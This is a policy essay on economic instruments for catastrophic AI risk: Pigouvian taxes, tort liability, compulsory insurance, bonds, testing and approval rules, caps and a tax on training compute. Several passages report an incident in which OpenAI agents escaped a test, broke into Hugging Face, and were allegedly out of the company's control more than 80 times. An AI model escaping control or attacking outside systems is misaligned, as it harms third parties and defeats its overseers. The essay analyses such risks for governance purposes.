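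The break-in's direct damage seems small next to what it revealed, so ordinary damages would badly understate its importance. But to apply Weil's formula, a court would have to decide what the break-in implies about the chance of a catastrophe, with as little evidence as a tax authority has. A very large award would also raise a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. It left room for exceptions where an especially bad act does little economic damage. Still, if Hugging Face's losses were $10 million, an invented figure, a $92 billion award would be 9,200 times the compensation.

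In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) also raises the due process problem and makes three other objections. Smaller harms that go together with the catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Estimates by courts and juries would vary widely. Developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

Weil has conceded another difficulty in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Companies might learn to prevent the warning accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. For example, OpenAI could stop a repeat of the July break-in by blocking its agents' access to Hugging Face, but the agents would be just as dangerous to everyone else. Weil proposes that punitive damages should depend heavily on how much a developer's efforts to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is sensible,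 but the court would have to estimate another number. Weil also accepts that liability does not work well for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce warnings.

Despite these limits, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil has a good case for harms that courts can trace and developers can pay for. His proposal can handle the largest risks only if warnings are fairly common and courts can interpret them, and nobody knows whether either condition will be met.

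### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance would also make the developer pay before any harm occurs. If the developer had to buy cover for the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 million, the same as the tax. The developer wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily, because 92% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The requirement makes developers more careful if insurers can check their testing. The $10 million of tests then cuts the premium by $50 million, so the developer runs them. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same whether or not the developer tests, and the developer has no financial reason to do so. It might then take less care than it did when its own $800 billion was at risk. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

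No private insurer could pay $10 trillion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six tests of whether a risk is insurable. Losses should be accidental, possible to estimate, independent of one another and limited in size. The premium should be acceptable to both sides, and the policyholder should not cause the loss on purpose. The risk of a chatbot inventing facts passes all six, but the risk of failure in a model that thousands of companies rely on does not, mainly because all of them could make claims at once.

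Independence makes an insurer's total losses predictable. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If all the companies use one model that has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models that AI agents depend on.

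The insurance on sale in 2026 reflects these limits. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no product that covers the combined losses from one model failing many customers. They relied mostly on insurers' public statements, so actual policies may cover less than their count suggests. Munich Re has covered failures of model performance since 2018. The specialist firm Armilla offers up to $25 million of AI liability cover, and its competitor AIUC offers up to $50 million, linked to an audit. Other insurers are withdrawing. Since January 2026, U.S. insurers that use Verisk's standard forms have been able to add an exclusion for generative AI, and W. R. Berkley has filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability.

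Many older insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. According to Trout and colleagues, these policies cover most of the risk from AI agents, and insurers haven't priced it. A company can therefore hand important work to unreliable agents without paying a higher premium, which weakens its incentive to avoid harm. Excluding AI restores that incentive for companies that can pay for the harm themselves, but it leaves the victims of poorer companies with nothing.

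Trout and colleagues think insurers could provide billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they share data and set premiums partly by testing the agents. Claims records alone would go out of date too fast, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance, so some optimism is to be expected. But for loss of control and mass-casualty weapons, even Trout and colleagues look beyond ordinary insurance. They suggest an insurer owned by the frontier developers, special liability rules, government backstops, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens.

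### The state as insurer of last resort

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes a mandatory government program for developers who train models above a certain size. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would take over their liability for disasters that private insurers can't cover. The developer of the hypothetical run would pay $100 million and owe nothing more. Trout notes that this can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax.

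The fee has to reflect the risk if it is to make developers careful. Trout criticizes the U.S. program for nuclear plants, which based its fees on each plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. (Trout draws other lessons from nuclear power, whose operators share a liability pool, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024).)

To set the AI fee, a government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and survey experts, including developers, about its probability. Nobody can check their answers against the facts, so Trout would reward the experts through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts put a risk above 1 in 10,000 and the group had predicted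 only 15%, those 30% would score well. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so giving their real opinion is their best chance of beating the group's prediction.

Developers would have an incentive to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining collusion heavily. These measures might well produce honest answers, but if the experts share a mistaken view of the risk, the method will reward them for reporting it.

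The survey question matters too. In Trout's example, experts estimate the probability of a disaster from an AI trained with a given amount of computation. A fee based only on that estimate would have the same fault as the nuclear fees, because a developer couldn't lower it by taking more care with a training run of the same size. For the fee to reward care, the experts would have to assess individual developers and their safeguards, which is much more work.

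The government's promise to pay also has limits. A $10 trillion payout would be about a third of the United States' annual output, and Trout acknowledges that governments, like everyone else, would be unable to pay damages for human extinction. The fee could still discourage runs that risk extinction, even though the insurance against it would be worthless.

### What lawsuits have done so far

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports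 that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant in its suit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and fined both OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000, trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more. But the most important demand is probably for an order to change OpenAI's practices, which would regulate safety directly instead of putting a price on the risk.

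OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). By then a coalition of states had written to the company, which was preparing to go public. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the decision, but so may embarrassment and pressure from investors. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, but those suits are much closer to ordinary product liability than to catastrophic risk.

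Legislators have begun to close some of the gaps. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives member states until December 9, 2026 to extend strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. A manufacturer can't escape liability under the directive merely because a third party's act contributed to the harm, which helps with some cases of misuse. California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, prevents companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. None of these measures helps if the damages exceed what the developer can pay.

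### Bonds, and a comparison

Governments could also require a bond, a deposit that the developer loses if it causes harm. A bond stops a company from paying its money out to shareholders before victims can claim it, or from avoiding liability by using a subsidiary with few assets. But the bond can't be larger than the developer can raise, and locking money up is expensive. If a $10 billion deposit earned five percentage points less than the developer could earn elsewhere, the bond would cost $500 million a year, five times the expected harm from the hypothetical run.

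Shavell's 1986 paper raises a similar objection to requiring a minimum level of assets. An owner who could easily pay $100,000 for the expected harm from a chemical plant might not have the $2 million needed to cover an actual accident. The requirement would keep that owner out of the business even if the plant were worth running.

| Instrument | What the state must know | Deterrence | Compensation | Main way it fails |
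|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Expected harm, in advance | Works even if the developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, but rewards only precautions that lower the tax | None, unless the government uses the revenue for it | The tax tracks the risk badly |
| Liability | Actual harm and who caused it | Rewards every precaution, but only up to the developer's assets | Good for small, traceable harms | Bankruptcy, missing proof or no surviving court |
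| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require. Insurers estimate the risk. | Good if insurers can observe care, and possibly harmful if they can't | Up to the policy limit | Many large claims arrive at once |
| Bond | How large a deposit to require, and later whether harm occurred | Puts the deposit at risk and nothing beyond it | Up to the deposit | The deposit is too small for a catastrophe or too costly for a sound firm |

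### Combining them without charging twice

An earlier paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. The 2010 paper reaches a similar result for liability and taxes, and gives a formula. Courts should make injurers pay for all the harm they are sued for, and the tax should cover only the rest:

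tax = (1 − p) × y

where p is the probability of a suit and y is the expected harm. If victims would sue over three-quarters of $100 million of expected harm, the tax should be $25 million.

Shavell's formula covers harm that doesn't lead to a suit, but the same subtraction works for harm that the developer can't afford to pay for. If victims were sure to sue over the hypothetical catastrophe, the developer would expect to pay them $8 million, so the tax should be $92 million. A developer that was taxed the full $100 million and also held liable would expect to pay $108 million in total, and might not go ahead with some worthwhile runs.

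A flat tax of $92 million still wouldn't make it worthwhile for the developer to spend $10 million on testing, because the tests would save it only $4 million in expected damages. The tax needs to fall along with the risk. With the tests, the expected harm is $50 million, of which liability covers $4 million, so the tax should be $46 million. Testing then saves the developer $46 million in tax and $4 million in expected damages, which add up to the $50 million that the tests are worth to outsiders.

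Weil's punitive damages would fill the same $92 million gap, so a government that adopted them in full shouldn't also charge the tax. Under Trout's program the government takes over the liability, so the full $100 million fee is correct. Insurance that pays part of the loss reduces the tax just as the developer's own assets do.

A tax on catastrophic risk should leave out smaller harms, such as the damage to Hugging Face, because courts can deal with those. Paying the tax shouldn't be a defense in court, or developers would lose their reason to take precautions that the tax authority can't see. If new statutes or a California victory made developers more likely to pay for a given harm, the tax on that harm should fall.

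## When testing, licensing or a cap does better than a tax

Taxes and liability both let developers decide whether to train and release a model. A government can also require tests before release, refuse a license to a model that fails them, or limit how much training the whole industry does. A tax lets firms act on their own knowledge of what an activity is worth, but that advantage shrinks if they misjudge the danger, or if slightly exceeding the safe level of activity would be disastrous.

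### A model of testing and release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares taxes with testing rules in a model with one developer and N households. The paper has changed a good deal between versions, and the 2024 revision has the most on taxes.

The developer first chooses how novel to make its AI model. A more novel model is worth more to users, but people are less sure how much harm it will do. In the first period, the developer either releases the model to everyone or tests it on a few users, which reveals something about the harm. In the second period, it either releases the model to everyone or withdraws it.

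Each license sold does the same harm to the developer and to every household, including households that don't use the model. Suppose there are nine households and a license is worth 10 to its buyer, after subtracting any harm the buyer expects from their own use. The developer can charge the full 10 and bears only its own share of the external harm, so it releases the model as long as the expected harm per household is no more than 10. The total harm to the nine households and the developer is ten times the harm to each, so release is worthwhile for society only if the expected harm per household is no more than 1.

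At an expected harm of 4, the developer earns 10 and loses 4 on each license, while society gains 10 and loses 40. It would be best for society to test the model on a few users first and withdraw it unless the estimated harm fell to 1 or less. But the developer still comes out ahead on each license, so it releases the model without the test.

Testing can make more ambitious models worth trying, because a model can still be withdrawn. In one of the paper's numerical examples, an unregulated developer chooses a novelty level of 0.6. A planner acting for society would choose 0.16 if it had to release the model to everyone at once, but 10.7 if it could test first.

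### Which taxes work

Suppose the developer has to pay for the harm to the nine households after it happens. If the expected harm is 4 each, the developer expects to pay 36 and suffer 4 itself, so it doesn't release. If it can pay in full and shares the regulator's view of the risk, this tax leads it to make every choice as society would, including the choice of novelty.

The tax fails under limited liability, a version of the judgment-proof problem, which the paper models by capping the tax at the developer's revenue. Suppose the expected harm of 4 per household comes from a 10% chance of 40. If the harm occurs, the developer owes 360 per license but pays only its revenue of 10, so its expected payment is 1. Adding its own expected harm of 4 gives an expected cost of 5, which is less than its revenue, so it releases.

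An upfront tax on expected harm still works. The developer owes 36 but can pay only the 10 it earns. That leaves nothing to offset the harm of 4 it expects to suffer itself, so it doesn't release the model. The limit on what it can pay matters only when society wouldn't want the model released anyway.

In a newer version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) qualify this result. They assume that a larger test is more likely to reveal the harm, and they find that the capped tax makes tests too large. In the example, society loses a net 30 for each test user (40 of harm less 10 of value). The developer loses only 4, because it hands over its revenue and suffers its own share of the harm.

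Both taxes work less well when the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk. Suppose the regulator expects a harm of 4 and the developer honestly expects 0.5. Under a tax on realized harm, the developer expects to pay 4.5 and suffer 0.5, so it releases. An upfront tax uses the regulator's estimate, but the developer still underrates the harm to itself. Guerreiro and colleagues would correct for this by adding the difference between the two estimates, here 3.5, to the tax. The regulator would then have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

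The conclusion that corrective taxes are unworkable for AI seems too strong for the upfront tax. The 3.5 corrects only for the developer's own exposure, and it looks large only because the developer is one of ten parties. In a country of 100 million households, it would be negligible next to the harm to everyone else. Disagreement about what a test will show matters more. An optimistic developer expects the test to clear its model, which distorts its choices of how many people to test on and how novel a model to build. The regulator would need to know the developer's private forecast of the result to correct those choices.

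### What approval solves and what it leaves

A regulator that can require tests and refuse a release doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In the example, the regulator allows an immediate release if its own estimate of the harm is 1 or less. Otherwise it orders a small test and approves the model only if the new estimate is 1 or less. Drug regulators work similarly, as the paper points out.

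Even if a regulator must approve each model, the developer can choose to build one that is too ambitious. Suppose a modest model would be worth 9 and do 4 of harm, while an ambitious one would be worth 12 and do 11 of harm. Society would gain 5 from the modest model and only 1 from the ambitious one. The developer bears a tenth of the harm, so it would gain 8.6 from the modest model and 10.9 from the ambitious one. It builds the ambitious model, and the regulator approves it because its value exceeds its harm. The regulator could threaten to approve only the modest model, but the developer won't believe this, because rejecting the ambitious model once it exists would give up a gain of 1.

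In the 2026 version, testing and approval achieve the best possible outcome. But in that version the AI model already exists and the developer no longer chooses its novelty, so the result doesn't show that the problem is solved.

All of this also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, which makes a small test fairly safe. Guerreiro and colleagues give a real example of such a test, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The assumption is reasonable for fraud or political polarization, but less so for loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test, before any release that an approval rule would cover. A license would have to cover training and internal testing as well to deal with that danger.

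### Prices versus quantities

Even if officials and developers agree about the danger, officials may not know what a training run is worth to developers. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a tax with a cap in that situation.

Suppose officials expect the first run each year to be worth $900 million to developers, the second $800 million, and so on. They want five runs, which they can get with a cap of five or a tax of $450 million per run. After they commit to one of these, every run turns out to be worth $200 million more, or $200 million less, than they expected. The loss from this mistake depends on the harm the runs cause.

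| Harm from each run | Policy | Loss if runs are worth more | Loss if runs are worth less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million for each of the first five, then $1 billion | Tax | $900 million | $500 million |
| $100 million for each of the first five, then $1 billion | Cap | None | None |
| $450 million for every run | Tax | None | None |
| $450 million for every run | Cap | $200 million | $200 million |

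In the top row, developers who find runs more valuable pay the tax and carry out seven. The cap would have prevented the sixth and seventh, which are worth $1.1 billion together but do $2 billion of harm. If every run does the same harm, the tax leads to the right number of runs whatever they are worth, while the cap blocks two runs worth more than the harm they do or allows two worth less.

When both curves are straight lines, the average gain from using a tax instead of a cap is

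σ² × (b − d) / (2b²)

where σ² is the variance of the officials' error about the value of runs, b is how fast the value of one more run falls, and d is how fast the harm from one more run rises. The cap wins if harm rises faster than value falls.

A tax with two rates could do as well as the cap in the steep case. It would charge $100 million for each of the first five runs and $1 billion for any further run. But officials would have to decide whose run counts as the sixth.

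Uncertainty about the harm itself is much larger for AI, but it doesn't favor either policy. If runs are more dangerous than anyone thought, the tax and the cap both still allow five. The exception is when danger and value rise together. This is quite likely with AI, because a breakthrough that makes models more useful to customers may also make them more useful to attackers. A fixed tax would then allow extra runs in the years when they are most dangerous, which favors the cap.

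A cap on the industry's training runs makes sense if the harm from each extra run rises sharply past some total, and officials know roughly what that total is. The harm could rise sharply after five runs a year, for example, if that is all inspectors can examine properly. If officials can't tell whether the rise comes at five runs or fifty, they would be guessing as much in setting a cap as in setting a tax.

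Harm probably rises most sharply with the capability of a single model. Below some level, a model adds little to what a terrorist can find in textbooks, but above it the model can guide an attack. A cap of five training runs doesn't help if one of the five crosses that level. Requiring approval for each model can help, and existing laws already use training computation thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The harm curve may also flatten again. Once anyone can download one model that guides attacks, a second adds much less harm, so stopping the first matters most.

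### Waiting to learn

Delaying a technology is valuable if time will show how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies an economy in which each sector can switch to a new, faster-growing technology such as generative AI. The technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it could not then switch back. Every year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

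In their illustration, the new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

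In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), faster growth calls for slower adoption, partly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's productivity. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a delay now gives up relatively little of it. The published paper limits this surprising result to cases where the damage is large.

A tax on using the technology before any disaster can produce the same path. For each sector it is

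tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Q is the sector's output with the new technology, and δ − γ is the damage that firms ignore, as a multiple of that output. The discount rate is ρ, and the technology's growth rate is g.

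If the ignored damage equals the sector's output, the illustration's figures give an initial tax of 36% of output when growth is 2.6%, and 250% when growth is 3.8%, which amounts to a ban. Nearly all of the increase comes from the denominator, the 4% discount rate minus the growth rate, which falls from 1.4% to 0.2%, so the case for a 60-year rollout is fragile.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. If harms show up only in use, society learns nothing about them by waiting.

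Suppose an AI system brings $1 billion of benefits a year and has a 35% chance of also doing $3 billion of harm a year. The expected harm is $1.05 billion a year, so nobody should adopt the system if using it won't reveal whether it is harmful. But if a year of full use would reveal this, and society could then withdraw a harmful system, adoption has an expected loss of $50 million in the first year and an expected gain of $650 million in the second. If society can't withdraw the system, full adoption loses another $50 million on average in the second year. Even then, society could start with a half-size rollout that has a 50% chance of exposing any harm, and expand it in the second year only if no harm is found. This would gain $100 million on average over the two years.

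Whether AI deployment is reversible depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. The type of harm matters too. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and argues that lab tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond, such as those of a new social media algorithm. For a catastrophe, the first clear signal might be the catastrophe itself, so faster adoption is a bad way to learn about the risk. Starting with a low tax and raising it if harm appears is reasonable only for the milder harms.

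### Tradable permits

A cap becomes more flexible if the government issues permits and lets firms trade them. If it issued five permits for large training runs, the five most valuable runs would go ahead, and officials would learn from the permit price what runs are worth. But the highest bidder may not be the most careful developer. A tax on computation has the same fault.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a cap-and-trade system to get AI companies to use less computation when running their models. The aim is to cut emissions and to let academics and smaller companies profit from being efficient. Safety is at most a side benefit, through less concentration of power in a few large companies.

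Two common ways to hand out free permits are grandfathering and benchmarking. Under grandfathering, a firm receives permits for a fraction of its past use, so one that used 100 units might get permits for 90. Under benchmarking, a firm's permits depend on its output and an efficiency standard, so a firm that doubles its output gets twice as many permits. Benchmarking rewards efficiency but doesn't limit the total, so it would be a poor way to cap a catastrophic risk.

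Efficiency can even work against safety. Bornstein and Bedi's main case is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which, they argue, responded to American limits on chip exports by finding ways to match leading models with far less computation. That is a success for their purposes, but it also suggests that a government may not be able to limit dangerous capabilities by limiting computation.

### Using a tax alongside approval

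Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so it gives a developer no reason to reduce the harm that an approved model still does. A tax on that harm gives the developer a reason to reduce it. In the earlier example, a developer that paid for the harm to other people would gain 5 from the modest model and 1 from the ambitious one, so it would build the modest one.

The first version of the Guerreiro paper supports a similar combination, but with liability instead of an upfront tax. In that version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. Mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even when developers had limited liability.

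Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A single tax rate slows adoption in every sector, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. AI-made disinformation could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy, so the platforms might adopt AI early despite the tax. A rule that bars the most dangerous uses until a set date can change the order. They find that combining the tax with such a rule is generally better than using either alone.

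The tax should cover only the expected harm that remains after approval. In the hypothetical training run, the tax was $92 million after subtracting expected damages. If the conditions for approval cut the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the tax should fall to $9.2 million. If they cut it to 1 in 100 million, the tax would be $92,000 and hardly worth collecting.

### Where testing is mandatory

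Some governments already require testing before release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior. The developers run these tests themselves and don't need a license. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. These rules mainly address the content the services produce, not catastrophic risk.

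Federal testing in the United States was still voluntary at the end of July 2026, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer advice but couldn't block the model or order changes.

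The bill would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for withholding access. At that minimum, a developer could skip the process for a year for $36.5 million, so a rich company might treat the fine as a price. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session. Since a tax can go through budget reconciliation and a testing mandate almost certainly can't, Congress could end up passing the tax without an approval rule.

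## Taxing training compute as a proxy for catastrophic risk

Congress can't measure catastrophic risk directly, so a tax on frontier AI would need a proxy. Rules aimed at the largest models usually use training compute, the total FLOP that go into training a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that compute is quantifiable and detectable, that governments can deny people access to it, and that very few companies make the chips. More compute also improves a model's performance fairly predictably. Because the largest runs are so expensive, only a handful of developers would owe the tax.

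Safety laws already use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A tax would require an actual count of operations, rather than just a finding that a model passed a threshold, because each operation would add to the tax owed.

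### Counting the operations

One way to estimate training compute is to use the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number adjusted during training) for each token of data. A model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 83 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^27 FLOP, the size of the hypothetical run.

The other way to calculate training compute is from the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time they run. For example, 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

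The two counts can differ even when the operator is honest. Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The usual terms are model FLOP for the unique operations and hardware FLOP for the total (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). On the hypothetical run, the same gap would add $50 million to a $100 million tax. A statute should probably count model FLOP, since the repeats add nothing to what the model can do, but then an auditor couldn't get the taxable figure from the chips alone.

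Small errors in measuring compute also matter more for a tax than for a threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept a developer's own estimate if it is within 30% of the true figure. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model exceeds a threshold, but here a 30% error would change the tax bill by $30 million.

*Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, supported by billing records and usage logs. The reports are meant to help police chip exports, but a tax authority could also use them to check developers' tax returns, much as it checks workers' returns against their employers' records.

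Developers with their own data centers are harder to check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its compute for serving customers and 20% for training, while using the whole facility for one large run. On the hypothetical run, that lie would cut the tax from $100 million to $20 million. The developer could also report stages of one run as several unrelated runs. A companion proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would attach secure processors to the chips. Each processor would pass on a "receipt" for the operations behind every intermediate result, so that an auditor could add up all the operations that went into the finished model.

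### Designing the tax

A tax of $100 million on 10^27 FLOP is $100 per 10^21 FLOP. (For simplicity, this ignores the small part of the harm that liability would cover.)

If a run became fully taxable once it passed 10^26 FLOP, crossing that threshold would trigger a $10 million tax, and many runs would stop just short of it. Exempting the first 10^26 FLOP for everyone would be better. The hypothetical developer would then pay $90 million, or $100 million if the rate rose to $111 per 10^21 FLOP. A developer and its affiliates should share one exemption a year. Otherwise, they could do ten runs of 10^26 FLOP and pay nothing.

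Sammet and Wale, who proposed a tax on large training runs in a report for an AI governance hackathon, preferred a flat rate to one that rises with the size of the run, even though the danger may rise steeply with a model's capability. Under a flat rate, the fee would fall less if somebody found a way to build a dangerous model with fewer parameters. Suppose officials know how many parameters such a model needs and set the fee at that size to an unaffordable $1 trillion. If somebody then finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the parameters, a flat rate reduces the fee to $500 billion, which is still unaffordable, while a steeply rising rate might reduce it by a factor of a million.

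A rising rate also rewards developers for splitting a large training run into smaller ones. If the tax rose with the square of compute, a developer who owed $100 million on one run of 10^27 FLOP would owe only $50 million on two runs of 5 × 10^26. A flat rate above an exemption is the safer choice as long as nobody knows at what level of compute the danger starts.

The tax should come due as the chips run, whether or not the run succeeds. If failed runs were exempt, a developer could declare a failure and start its next run from the half-trained model. Models can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Because it seems unfair to tax a run that crashes and leaves a useless model, the developer should get a refund if it deletes the unfinished model and an auditor confirms that no later model drew on it.

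The count should include fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, and every other later stage, as California's threshold does. Sammet and Wale point out that a flat rate makes this easy because the tax on each stage depends only on the compute that stage adds. Faivre and Cen worry that a tax on all training would discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs. The exemption mostly addresses this concern. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a hospital could fine-tune the hypothetical model without owing anything. Someone who wanted to remove the model's safeguards could do the same. No plausible charge per FLOP would prevent that, so licensing or criminal law should address it.

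The developer that directs the training run should owe the tax, because it chooses the model's size and how much care to take. The developer and its cloud provider should report the run separately, and an auditor whom neither can dismiss should compare their reports.

### Where compute and danger part company

This table uses invented harms to show how training compute can fail to predict danger. The tax is $100 per 10^21 FLOP, with no exemption.

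| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Expected harm | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical model | 10^27 | $100 million | $100 million |
| A distilled copy, equally dangerous | 10^26 | $100 million | $10 million |
| An equally dangerous model trained two years later | 1.4 × 10^26 | $100 million | $14 million |
| An equally dangerous specialized biology model | 10^24 | $100 million | $100,000 |
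| A very large weather model | 10^27 | Almost none | $100 million |

A developer distills a model by training a smaller one on its answers. The copy in the table takes a tenth of the compute to train, so its developer pays a tenth of the tax, though the copy is just as dangerous. With the exemption, the developer would pay nothing. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, notes that at that size distillation usually gives better results than reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and costs much less. So the cheapest way to build a strong small model is often to distill another developer's large one.

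Lawmakers can partly close this gap. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A tax could treat the distilled copy as if it had used all 10^27 FLOP. That would be too harsh on a developer that distills its own model to serve customers more cheaply, since this adds little danger. The treatment makes more sense for a rival that copies the model, because another company could then misuse it or let it be stolen.

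Better training methods reduce the tax on a given level of capability even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that pace, the tax on an equally capable model would fall from $100 million to $14 million in two years. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could fall to anywhere from about $2.5 million to $31 million.

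*The Closing Window* (2026) gives an even wider range, with the compute needed falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep charging $100 million for the same capability, the government would have to raise the rate after one year to between $300 and $6,000 per 10^21 FLOP. An automatic yearly increase wouldn't work well, because progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that language models now use.

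A more practical method would be to look each year for new models that match an old one with less compute, and reset the tax rate accordingly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to check its own estimates. Even with these updates, no tax on compute could work in a future that *The Closing Window* considers, in which one consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

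Reinforcement learning makes the tax base harder to define. Much of its compute goes into generating the model's attempts, which looks to an outside auditor much like serving customers. A statute that counted only the first stage of training would leave this compute untaxed. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across several sites, because the chips need to exchange updates less often.

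Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it think longer about each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a way to reach frontier capabilities without more training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that companies already spend about four times as much compute on running models as on training them, so a training tax covers only about a fifth of the total. If a developer could halve its training compute by making the model think ten times as long, its tax would fall to $50 million. The danger might also fall a little, because each attack would cost more, but probably not by half.

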